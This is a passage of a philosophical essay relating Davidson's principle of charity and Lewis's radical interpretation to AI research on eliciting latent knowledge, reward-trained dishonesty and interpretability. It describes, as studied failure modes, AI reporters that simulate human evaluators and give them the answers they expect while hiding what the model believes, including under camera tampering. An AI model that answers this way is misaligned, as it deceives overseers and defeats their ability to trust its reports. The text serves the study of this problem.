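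Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes Davidson's version of the comparison, which uses preferences. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 correctly represent how much someone values three options, so do −17, −2 and +13, which you get by multiplying the first set by 15 and subtracting 32. In both sets, the step from the first option to the second is as big as the step from the second to the third, and that is all the numbers were meant to represent. Pietroski thinks this is a good reply to anyone who infers from several correct descriptions that there is nothing to describe. On this view, meaning is whatever stays the same in all the interpretations that work.

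The comparison fits the Rome example well because the same sentences are true under both interpretations, and anyone who knows that the second interpreter has moved everything 100 miles south can convert one into the other.

Davidson's other example fits the comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius less well. Someone regularly calls emeralds "blue". You can take them to mean green, so that they are right about emeralds, or to mean blue, so that they are wrong. Davidson thought that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations, although considerations like those in the yawl case might make one more reasonable. As with the temperature scales, you can easily convert one interpretation into the other. But the interpretations differ on whether the speaker has made a mistake, while converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change whether the pond has frozen.

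Davidson could answer by comparing interpretations to temperature scales. The number for 20 degrees Celsius is twice the number for 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. So if we have only these two scales, it makes no sense to ask whether one day was twice as warm as another. He could say that it likewise makes no sense to ask whether the speaker is really wrong about emeralds. That would be consistent, but most of us think that whether someone has made a mistake is a good question, and often an important one.

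In comments to the Florida Philosophical Association in 2006, Rawling, a former student of Davidson's, pressed the comparison with measurement further. You can convert feet to yards by dividing by three, but no general formula converts one interpretation of a person into another. Converting units also works because the measured objects and their order from shortest to longest stay the same. Rawling asked what stays the same between interpretations of a person. It can't be the person's beliefs, since the interpretations disagree about those, and the beliefs may not even match up one to one. Suppose someone moves a hand to their ear. One interpretation treats this as a signal and explains it by what they wanted to communicate and to whom. Another treats it as a scratch, which needs a much shorter explanation, or none in terms of beliefs. If both interpretations fit everything else the person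 does, all they have in common is the person's dispositions to move in certain ways. Rawling concluded that beliefs would then be no more than convenient fictions, which is awkward for Davidson, whose method begins by assuming that people have beliefs and that most of them are true.

*Davidson between Wittgenstein and Tarski* (Rorty, 1997) quotes a passage in which Davidson admits one difference between the two cases. We can agree on the properties of numbers before we use them to measure anything, but we can't agree beforehand on the sentences we use to describe other people's thoughts, because reaching that agreement would require us to interpret each other.

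Rawling leaves Davidson one reply, which is to show that interpretation is much less indeterminate than Davidson supposed. The example of the signal and the scratch is only a sketch, and a closer look at the person's behaviour might well settle it, such as whether they waited until somebody was watching and tried again when nobody responded.

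## Does charity mislead when the machine knows more than we do?

Davidson's interpreter can see the rain as well as Kurt can. Charity works there because the interpreter is a good judge of what Kurt is talking about, so Kurt is probably right when the two agree. But people question a powerful AI system because it may have detected something they missed, and when it has, an interpretation on which it agrees with them is wrong.

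### A diamond and a deceived camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences for one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of the sequences it finds might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. To predict the video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the trick somewhere in its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They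 call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because the predictor's knowledge is latent, or hidden, in those states.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to have people answer such questions about many runs of the vault, and then adjust the reporter until its answers match theirs. Two very different reporters could come out of this. A direct translator answers with what the predictor itself takes to be so. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer. Here is how they would do on four runs:

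| Run | People's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes up a photograph, but the edge shows | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect recording | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data include the fourth run, the direct translator matches people's answers three times out of four and the human simulator matches them every time. Training then favours the simulator because it copies their mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this case aside and assume that people answer only when they are sure and right. That leaves the first three runs, on which the two reporters tie, so the answers don't favour the honest one.

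Suppose people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. One reporter, the direct translator, finds the point where the diamond is and picks the description that fits. The other, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and reasons from them as a person would.

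Davidson was writing about people, so applying his principle here is an inference, but the fit is close. Training a reporter on human answers enforces the correspondence half of charity more strictly than Davidson did. He allowed for mistakes that the interpreter could explain, whereas here every disagreement counts against the reporter. The human simulator applies charity without limit, interpreting the predictor as agreeing with us about everything, whatever the predictor takes to be true about the diamond. *ELK prize results* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, illustrates this with two worlds that look the same on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. Unlike the direct translator, the human simulator gives the same answers in both.

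Triangulation does not help either, because it can separate only causes that sometimes vary independently. People can label a run confidently only when they can tell what happened, so confident labels leave out the runs in which the diamond's appearance differs from its actual state without anyone noticing.

### Two theorems about rewarding answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove versions of both results, the one with human mistakes and the one without. They treat the predictor and the reporter as a single agent that answers questions, and describe its situation with a causal influence diagram, which is a network of variables joined by arrows. The variables are facts about the world, the agent's decisions, and the rewards it receives. An arrow from one variable to another means the second depends on the first. If the second is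 a decision, the arrow means the agent can observe the first when it decides.

In one of their examples, an agent sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so arrows run from sunshine to the measurements. But no arrow can run from sunshine to the reward, because the developers did not observe the sun either and cannot reward the agent for being right about it.

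Friedl and colleagues separate truthfulness from honesty by using one diagram for how the world works and another for how the agent believes it works.

- The answer *y* is **truthful** if *Y* really has the value *y*.
- The answer *y* is **honest** if no other value is more probable by the agent's own lights. That is, Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every value *y′*, with the probabilities taken from the agent's own diagram.

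A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. A referee who ignores the linesmen, wrongly thinking they have taken bribes, may also be honest and wrong.

An evaluator now scores the agent, giving it one point when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and nothing otherwise. The evaluator makes what Friedl and colleagues call a learnable mistake when the agent, given what it can observe, would guess one thing about the world and another about what the evaluator will say. Theorem 5.1 states that if this happens anywhere in training, every "robustly capable" agent, meaning one that does as well as possible in every training situation, is dishonest and gives the evaluator's answer.

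An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the diamond is gone, and knows that the evaluator will say "yes, it is there" whenever the picture looks right, as it does now. Answering "yes" earns a point for certain, and answering "no" earns nothing. Now suppose instead that the evaluator knows the truth but presses the wrong button at random one time in ten. "No" then earns a point with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and "yes" with probability 0.18, so the honest answer has the higher expected score. Random slips do no harm because the agent cannot predict them, but it can predict the mistakes an evaluator will make when the camera shows a convincing false picture.

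Theorem 5.1 applies to almost all environments that meet two conditions. The best way to answer must depend on how likely the various facts are, and the agent's answers must not affect its reward by changing the world. The second condition fits a quiz better than a working vault, where people act on the answers. The theorem's requirement that the agent perform perfectly matters more. If the evaluator is fooled in one run in a thousand, an honest agent loses only a thousandth of the reward. The theorem excludes this agent because it is not quite optimal, but real training might well stop at such an agent.

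Theorem 5.2 states that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator, even if the evaluator judges perfectly throughout training, as long as the evaluator would go wrong in some situation outside it. The proof compares two goals the agent could have, giving its best guess about the truth and matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, so an agent that always matches the evaluator performs perfectly there. Outside training, that agent repeats the evaluator's errors. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the model may have learned to predict what the engineer would say, and it would then miss flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot.

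The assumption of indifference already contains much of this conclusion, since it means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. The theorem gives no probability that training will produce the bad one. It shows that perfect labels alone don't guarantee honesty, so anyone who expects honesty must explain what makes training favour it.

The theorems also assume away the problems that worried Quine. The agent's diagram has the same variables as the true one, and each question picks out exactly one of them, so the agent and the developers never disagree about what "diamond" refers to. Elicitation can still fail because of underdetermination, since there is a fact about which goal the agent has but the training data do not reveal it.

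Friedl and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's variables differ from ours. They also leave open training strategies that involve looking inside the agent, and suggest getting feedback from interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network's internal states represent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar distinction between Davidson and David Lewis. Davidson's interpreter, like the one in the theorems, has only behaviour to go on, while Lewis's may also use the physical facts about what happens inside the subject.

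### Would a simpler reporter be an honest one?

Real training methods usually find some solutions more easily than others, and developers can add a penalty for features they dislike. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity, in the hope that the honest solution is simpler. A direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor, while a human simulator needs a whole human picture of the world and a method of reasoning with it.

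The length of the human simulator depends only on people, but the length of the direct translator also depends on the predictor. Suppose that a human simulator takes a million lines of code, and that a translator takes 100,000 lines to work out how many people are in a room from a predictor that represents solid bodies. If the predictor represents only molecules, the translator must first find the bodies among them. A predictor that represents atoms adds another layer, and one that represents physical fields adds a third. If each layer triples the length, the translator grows to 300,000 lines, then 900,000, then 2.7 million, at which point a preference for short programs selects the human simulator. These figures are invented, and Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is not very realistic, but they think other differences between a predictor's concepts and ours could have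 the same effect.

Penalising slow reporters runs into a similar problem. The direct translator should be quick, since it only has to look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor tracks ten trillion variables and the answer depends on most of them, the lookup itself takes a long time, while simulating human reasoning takes no longer than before. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this approach. Some human inferences are extremely hard to carry out in full, so well-chosen training questions might make simulating them slower than translating. They neither found such a set of questions nor showed that none exists.

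*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the finished video last, so a reporter that needs it should receive a larger penalty than one that uses the diamond's position, which is computed earlier. In its counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond for ever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter can therefore reduce its penalty by stopping as soon as it knows what people will believe, and it then says that the diamond is safe.

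These cases are imagined, and nobody has measured how long or how slow either reporter would be for a real system. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy once they can think of one plausible case in which it fails. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes in its early 2022 contest for better strategies, and it began many of its replies by supposing that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than direct translation. Such counterexamples show that a preference for simple or fast reporters does not guarantee honesty, but they give little evidence of how often that preference would lead to a dishonest reporter in practice.

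Coherence, the other half of charity, helps more. Suppose that in a series of ten thefts, a screen showing the diamond goes up in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after that. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames and leaves no trace on the video. The direct translator outputs "gone" for all ten runs, but the human simulator outputs "gone" for the first nine and "safe" for the tenth, although almost nothing has changed between the ninth and the tenth. A person who compared the runs could notice this, even if each answer looked reasonable by itself.

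One proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes a little. The Alignment Research Center replied that a small internal change can greatly alter the predictor's view of the world. For example, if the predictor stored that view as sentences, inserting the word "not" would be a small change that reversed a sentence's meaning.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that a bad reporter could always learn to pass consistency checks by working out which stories would look consistent to people. They reasoned that otherwise the checks would be enough on their own to establish the truth, which seems too much to expect, since more than one consistent story can usually fit the evidence. But keeping up a false story across many runs takes work, and they thought it might take more work than translating honestly. They called their own argument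 against consistency checks far from watertight.

### Dictionaries that make the teacher right

A human simulator does not really interpret the predictor, since it needs only the actions and the video. So you might require the reporter to be a proper translator, with a dictionary that connects words to parts of the predictor's network, and to report whatever the dictionary implies without altering answers to please people. c.trout (2022) argues in the forum post *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* that even guaranteeing this would not be enough.

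Training adjusts the dictionary until it makes the teacher's answers true. In logical terms, it searches for a model of those answers, which is an assignment of objects and properties to the words that makes every sentence true. Sentences usually have many models, only one of which is intended. In c.trout's example, training connects the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs.

To see how this could happen, suppose that the vault also contains a tray of eggs:

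| Run | Teacher's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Predictor's state for the diamond | Predictor's state for the eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Present | Present |
| A thief takes everything | No | Gone | Gone |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy and leaves the eggs | Yes | Gone | Present |

A dictionary that connects "diamond" to the diamond makes the teacher right in two of the three runs, while one that connects the word to the eggs makes the teacher right in all three, so training selects the second. Both dictionaries are honest in c.trout's sense, because each accurately reports what it reads from the predictor.

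Unlike Quine's permutations, this scrambled dictionary can change which sentences come out true. It matches the teacher's answers only on these three runs. If the next thief takes the diamond in full view and leaves the eggs, the dictionary will give the wrong answer, and the teacher will notice.

More training data should therefore rule out many scrambled dictionaries. c.trout agrees, adding that few things in nature have exactly the same structure, so most false matches should fail given enough questions. But more data does not help where the teacher is reliably wrong, because each additional glass copy that fools the teacher counts against the correct dictionary. c.trout also expects scrambled dictionaries to be easier to find when the network is large compared with the number of answers it has to fit, because there are more places to look for a match.

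c.trout's other example is a procedure that builds a new dictionary whenever it needs one. It first works out what the teacher would say, and then finds an interpretation of the network that makes this true. c.trout calls such procedures Gödelizers, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has a model.

Making one sentence true is easy. For example, "The diamond is on the pedestal" becomes a true statement about the network if "the diamond" refers to the network's 12th unit, "the pedestal" refers to its 40th, and "is on" applies to that pair of units. It becomes false if "is on" applies to some other pair instead. What the predictor has worked out makes no difference in either case. The procedure can even use a different dictionary for each question, unless the training somehow prevents this.

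It is hard to see why training would produce a Gödelizer. Once a reporter has predicted the teacher's answer, it can just give that answer, with no need to build a dictionary afterwards. c.trout grants that the example looks contrived, but suggests that a network might learn to construct suitable interpretations without first simulating the teacher, and leaves this as a question for research. Even if no real system works this way, the example shows that it is useless to require a reporter's answers to be true of the predictor under at least one interpretation, because some interpretation will make almost any answer true. The requirement has to specify the right interpretation, and the teacher's opinions about the vault do not determine which one that is.

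### What the predictor believes and what is true

c.trout thinks the reporter is meant to tell us what the predictor believes, so it would be a mistake to try to solve this by rewarding the reporter for the truth about the vault instead of for what people think about it. If the predictor wrongly believes the diamond is safe, a reporter that aims at the truth should say that the diamond is gone, while one that aims at the predictor's beliefs should say that it is there. The second answer is false, but it tells you what the machine thinks, which c.trout argues you need to know to judge whether the machine is trying to do what people want.

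A reporter that aimed at the truth would also have to correct the predictor wherever it was wrong. That would take something like a separate scientific investigation of the vault, and with the results in hand you would hardly need the predictor. On c.trout's reading, Christiano and colleagues drift towards this harder project when they try to give the human evaluators ever better information. But they state the problem in a way that is closer to c.trout's view, since they count a reporter as failing when the system knows that a different answer is better. Friedl and colleagues also use a definition of honesty that targets belief.

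For very capable systems, the two targets may nearly coincide. Friedl and colleagues (2026, Theorem 4.1) prove that, in suitable environments, the best guesses of an agent above a certain level of capability about a fact are always correct if its observations are enough to settle that fact. Such an agent is honest exactly when it is truthful. The result builds on earlier work by two of the paper's co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent that does well enough across many changes in its environment must have learned how the environment works.

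With this theorem it is easier to say where charity goes wrong. To interpret Kurt, we start from our own belief that it is raining, take it to be true, and then assume that Kurt has got it right. The first step goes from our belief to the truth, and the second from the truth to Kurt's belief. For a very capable machine that can observe enough, the theorem makes the second step safer than it is for Kurt. But the first step is less safe, because the questions we most want to ask are ones on which our own belief is a poor guide. (Drawing this moral about Davidson's principle is an inference from the theorem.)

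The theorem also makes rewarding truth useful in training, even if belief is the target. Suppose an infallible video review checks all of a referee's calls after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. The best policy is to make the call that seems most likely to be right, which is the honest call even when it turns out to be wrong. Rewarding truth therefore encourages honesty wherever someone can find out the truth. The robber with the perfect recording is a problem because no such review exists in that case.

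### Putting ourselves in the machine's place

Grandy's principle of humanity is a better guide than plain agreement because it starts from the subject's evidence rather than the interpreter's. The predictor has processed the whole sequence of actions, including the one that sends a recording to the camera. A person who had followed that sequence would conclude that the diamond was gone, so we should attribute that belief to the predictor, even if the video seems to show the diamond still in place.

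Christiano and colleagues discuss a training strategy that does something like this, although they do not mention Grandy. One person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching, and the operator's answers serve as the training data. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer who checks only 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will often disagree with the operator, who knows what happened, so the direct translator will do better.

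But a reporter could also do well by simulating a more careful person who checks all hundred weaknesses. This improved human simulator catches everything the operator can devise. It still fails when the machine exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, because even the most careful person would see nothing suspicious in that plan.

AI assistants might teach people some of these facts. Christiano and colleagues worry that this could take far more computing than training the predictor did, since a network can learn to predict how a protein folds without anyone being able to explain why it folds that way. Some entrants in the contest suggested training a reporter on a series of increasingly well-informed evaluators, hoping it would continue the series until it reached the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might instead simulate an evaluator somewhat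 better than any in the training data, who could still miss some kinds of tampering.

The principle of humanity therefore lets interpretation succeed in more cases, but only where people can work out what the machine's evidence supports. An interpreter can easily imagine being in Paul's place at Grandy's party, but cannot imagine being in the place of a machine that relies on physics the interpreter has never learned.

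c.trout proposes changing the question that people answer. Instead of asking them about the vault, you would show interpretability experts a specified part of the network, ask what it represents, and train the reporter to give the same reading. You would start with small parts and work up to the conclusions that the network has reached about the diamond. An expert can be right that some part of the network represents a stolen diamond while sharing everyone else's belief that the diamond is safe. Agreement with the expert then no longer requires the predictor to agree with us about the vault.

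c.trout also suggests following the network through its training and noting when each concept first appears. We know what "Neptune" refers to partly because astronomers gave a particular planet that name in 1846 and others learned it from them. In the same way, if a network is about to learn to recognise cats, an expert can watch for a new part that responds to cats, and can use this later to interpret whatever that part develops into.

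c.trout acknowledges that interpretability methods were not good enough for the proposal in 2022, and that a reporter trained to predict experts' readings of the network would copy any systematic errors in them. Theorem 5.1 describes the same danger if the expert is treated as the evaluator, though Friedl and colleagues do not apply it to this case. The experts therefore need a way to check their readings that does not depend on what anyone believes about the diamond. For example, they could alter the part of the network that they think represents the theft and see whether the predicted video changes as it should.

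## Does access to a machine's internals settle what it means?

Experts who study a network's internals have evidence that Quine's linguist never had. They can read every number the network computes, rerun it on any input, and change one number while holding the others fixed to see what effect it has. But Quine thought that even the complete physical facts would not rule out rival translations. The American philosopher David Lewis, who gave an imaginary interpreter those same facts, was more hopeful that they could settle what a speaker means.

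### Karl and the physical facts

In *Radical Interpretation*, a reply to Davidson's paper of the same name, Lewis (1974) describes an imaginary man, Karl. We start knowing nothing about what Karl believes, desires or means, but everything about him as a physical system, including where his particles are, what light and sound have reached him, how he has moved, and what he would have done if things had been different. From this we have to work out what he believes and desires, both in our words and in his, and what his sentences mean.

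Nobody could do this for a real person, and Lewis was not suggesting that anyone try. He wanted to know how far the physical facts determine the facts about a mind. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs, and he listed six constraints on a correct interpretation:

- **Charity.** Karl believes and desires roughly what we would in his place, given his evidence and training.
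- **Rationalisation.** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea.
- **Truthfulness.** He tries to speak truly and expects others to do the same. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants to avoid shouting it when there is no lion, and he believes there is one when he hears it.
- **Generativity.** A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
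- **Manifestation.** What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.
- **Triangle.** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis took these from common sense about people, and thought that they define belief, desire and meaning. Whatever fits them well enough is what Karl believes. But a predictor that only forecasts video gives them little to work with. It doesn't talk, so the four constraints that involve language have nothing to apply to, and it doesn't act, so neither does Rationalisation. That leaves Charity, which is least reliable when the machine knows more than we do. (Lewis was writing about people, so this application is an inference.)

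Lewis also disagreed with Davidson about where to start. Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis suspected that the problem of interpreting these sentences, taken by itself, might have many solutions. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, and then the meanings of his sentences. He would infer the beliefs and desires from Karl's evidence and everything Karl does, treating speech like any other behaviour.

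David Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. Quine's examples had convinced him that the meanings of whole sentences do not fix what their parts refer to. He also expected cases, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief, in which no interpretation fits every constraint perfectly and several balance them reasonably well. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still assign different beliefs to the same person. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

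Lewis called this a credo, and no proof could have changed his mind. His position is less dogmatic than it sounds if the constraints define belief, because a definition that allows two contradictory answers may well be incomplete. But our ordinary concept of belief might be loose enough to allow both.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that we should interpret Karl as a member of his kind. In one model of pocket calculator, for example, a certain hardware state might store a particular number in register 17. If a defective calculator of that model is in this state, we would still say that it has the number in register 17, even though the state no longer has its usual effects. The kind is hard to specify for a neural network, since two networks with the same design and training data can organise their units quite differently. Lewis admitted that even human brains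 might vary too much for this idea to help. If several interpretations tied for best, he thought we could credit Karl with only the beliefs they all assign or, more daringly, with every belief that any of them assigns.

### What a state correlates with and what it causes

Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Lewis's problem to machines. The interpreter gets the computational facts, which include the network's structure, its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the numbers it computes while it processes an input), and its inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its surroundings. Engineers have nearly all the computational facts about a network, whereas nobody has all the physical facts about a real Karl.

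Chalmers wants to use a machine's internals to build a thought log, a running list of what the system believes, wants and intends. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that moving its queen to a certain square will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and then makes it. The log has to distinguish these attitudes, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start a war. The log can't be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on endlessly. It could list just the thoughts that are active or important.

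Writing the log requires a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most such theories. Under information principles, a state's content depends on what the state correlates with, so a unit that is active when and only when the network is shown cats represents cats. Under use principles, content depends on what the state causes. If amplifying a unit makes the network produce text about cats, that is a reason to think the unit represents cats. Probes, which are small models trained to read a piece of information off a network's activations, rely mainly on information, and experiments that alter activations rely mainly on use.

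Activations often affect a network's output in the way their correlations suggest. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found activations that correlated with a black piece on a particular square. When they altered these activations to match a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a board with one there.

But the information principle and the use principle can disagree. Suppose one unit in the predictor for the diamond vault is active in exactly the training runs in which somebody unplugs the alarm. In 95% of those runs, a thief then takes the diamond. If you switch the unit on by hand during a quiet run, the predicted video shows an empty pedestal. Under the information principle, the unit represents that the alarm is unplugged, because that is what it correlates with best. Under the use principle, it represents that the diamond is gone, because that is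 what it makes the predictor forecast.

Suppose a technician unplugs the alarm to change a battery, leaves the diamond alone, and the unit becomes active. The predictor is right about the alarm on the first reading and wrong about the diamond on the second. A third reading, that a theft is probably under way, fits both principles fairly well but neither perfectly. This looks like the kind of case where Lewis expected several reasonable compromises.

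How the rest of the network uses the unit might help decide between the readings. If other parts use it to predict that no siren will sound, even in runs where the diamond stays put, the use principle also gives some support to the reading about the alarm. Chalmers notes that many theories now combine the two principles. The information principle works better for perception and the use principle for abstract concepts such as democracy, though use often fits several readings.

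Applying the principles also requires facts from outside the network. Most philosophers think what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If the predictor's cameras were connected to a computer simulation of the vault, its activations could be the same, but they would correlate with a simulated diamond rather than a real one. Chalmers suggests that we can often avoid this problem by using a description that fits both cases, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

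### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Before asking what a network believes, researchers often ask which algorithm it runs and which parts of it run that algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standard methods give a single answer to this question. They trained networks small enough that they could search nearly all possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

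There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to work out whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), and then output 1 if the first holds and the second doesn't. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds. An explanation of the network says which steps it takes and which neurons carry them out. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways:

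1. **Starting from the network.** They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each smaller network that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of the remaining neurons, and found an average of 535.8 ways of assigning gates to each smaller network, or 45,543 explanations in total.
2. **Starting from an algorithm.** They took a step of an algorithm, such as OR, and looked for neurons that might hold its result. To test a candidate, they copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another. The output should then change just as the algorithm's would if someone changed the result of that step. They tried two algorithms. Both passed this swap test perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching steps to neurons between them.

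An example with invented numbers shows how one neuron can match two gates:

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Counts as 1 if above 0.3 | Counts as 1 if above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. If a network has two neurons like this, you can call the first OR and the second AND, or the other way round, and the output is "OR and not AND" either way.

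Larger networks had more explanations. Going from two neurons per hidden layer to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because it seems odd to reject a completely different account for having one extra neuron.

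These counts exaggerate the disagreement. The same algorithm found in two places is counted as two conflicting explanations, but a network can do a calculation twice, and then both explanations are right. The search also allowed only gates with the values 0 and 1, but the neuron in the table is better described as counting how many inputs are 1, which avoids the choice between OR and AND. Still, if two different algorithms pass the same test on the same network, passing the test doesn't show which one the network runs.

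### Matching any network to any algorithm

In larger networks, the result of a step may be spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore redescribe a layer's activations in new coordinates before they swap anything. The redescription must be reversible, so that it loses no information.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a simple example. A machine receives two pairs of digits and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. It stores whether the first pair matches and the final answer. You can work out from these two values whether the second pair matches, so you can redescribe the machine as storing one result for each pair. This description correctly predicts the result of every corresponding intervention, but no part of the machine holds the result for the second pair alone. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve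 Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not show where a system represents each thing.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible redescription they like. Their main theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
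2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers, in the right order, for the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task passes the swap test on the network. Roughly, this is because the activations in each layer identify the input. A complicated enough redescription can recover the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activations to values that produce the matching output. Sutter and colleagues think the second and third assumptions are approximately true of real language models.

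Their experiments suggest that this problem arises in practice. They first trained a network on a version of the matching-pairs task. When they used only linear redescriptions, which here amount to rotating the activations, the match with the correct algorithms got much worse in the third layer. This drop seemed to show where the network did the relevant computation, but it disappeared with more flexible redescriptions. Flexible redescriptions scored over 80% even on networks that still had random weights.

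They then tested Pythia, a family of small language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm works out which person is giving and names the other. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with flexible redescriptions, the algorithm matched models of every size, and the match was perfect when the weights were still random.

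One algorithm for the first task, which copies part of the input before computing the answer, never got much above 50%, probably because the redescriptions weren't flexible enough. Redescriptions trained on one set of names also did badly on sentences with new names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect redescription exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

### Does a rock compute everything?

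In 1988 Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem when he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite computation. Suppose a program alternates between ON and OFF each second for four seconds. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each second. If we define ON as the rock's first or third state and OFF as its second or fourth, the rock goes through ON, OFF, ON, OFF, just as the program does. John Searle similarly claimed that, under some description, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

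According to Geiger and colleagues, such arguments convinced many philosophers that implementing a program takes more than a mapping from physical states to the program's states. In the 1990s Chalmers replied that the object must also have separate parts that correspond to the program's parts and affect each other in the same way. If the program has a switch that would stop the alternation, the rock must also have a part that would stop the alternation if it were changed, and it has no such part.

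Sutter and colleagues' theorem is harder to dismiss than Putnam's, because the swap test already checks what would happen if one part were different. Requiring separate parts doesn't help much either, since a redescription can supply new parts. But the theorem is weaker than Putnam's in that it applies only to systems whose layers keep all the information about the input and can still produce any output, which isn't true of a rock.

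In both cases, the computation we find seems to come mostly from the mapping rather than the machine. We wrote the definition of ON by consulting the program's history. The network with random weights never learned the task, so the flexible redescription of it must have learned it instead.

### What could justify restricting the mappings?

The obvious response is to allow only simple mappings, such as the linear ones most researchers already use. The theorem does not apply to linear mappings, but restricting the choice to simple ones needs a justification.

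One possible justification is that networks store information linearly. There is evidence that they often do, but also that they sometimes don't. A test that assumes linear storage can't settle the question. Sutter and colleagues noticed that the scores of linear mappings roughly tracked the Pythia model's performance on the task during training, while the most flexible mappings scored almost perfectly throughout. They felt that this favoured linear mappings, but admitted that they could not say formally why.

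A better reason, suggested by their experiments, is that a mapping shouldn't supply the knowledge it is supposed to find. If it scores perfectly on a network that knows nothing, its score on a trained network is little evidence of what that network knows. This reason does not depend on how networks store information. It does cause a problem for eliciting knowledge, though this is an inference that Sutter and colleagues do not discuss. Christiano and colleagues warned that a direct translator might have to be very complex if the predictor's concepts are far from ours. So a limit strict enough to exclude every mapping that does the task itself might also exclude the direct translator.

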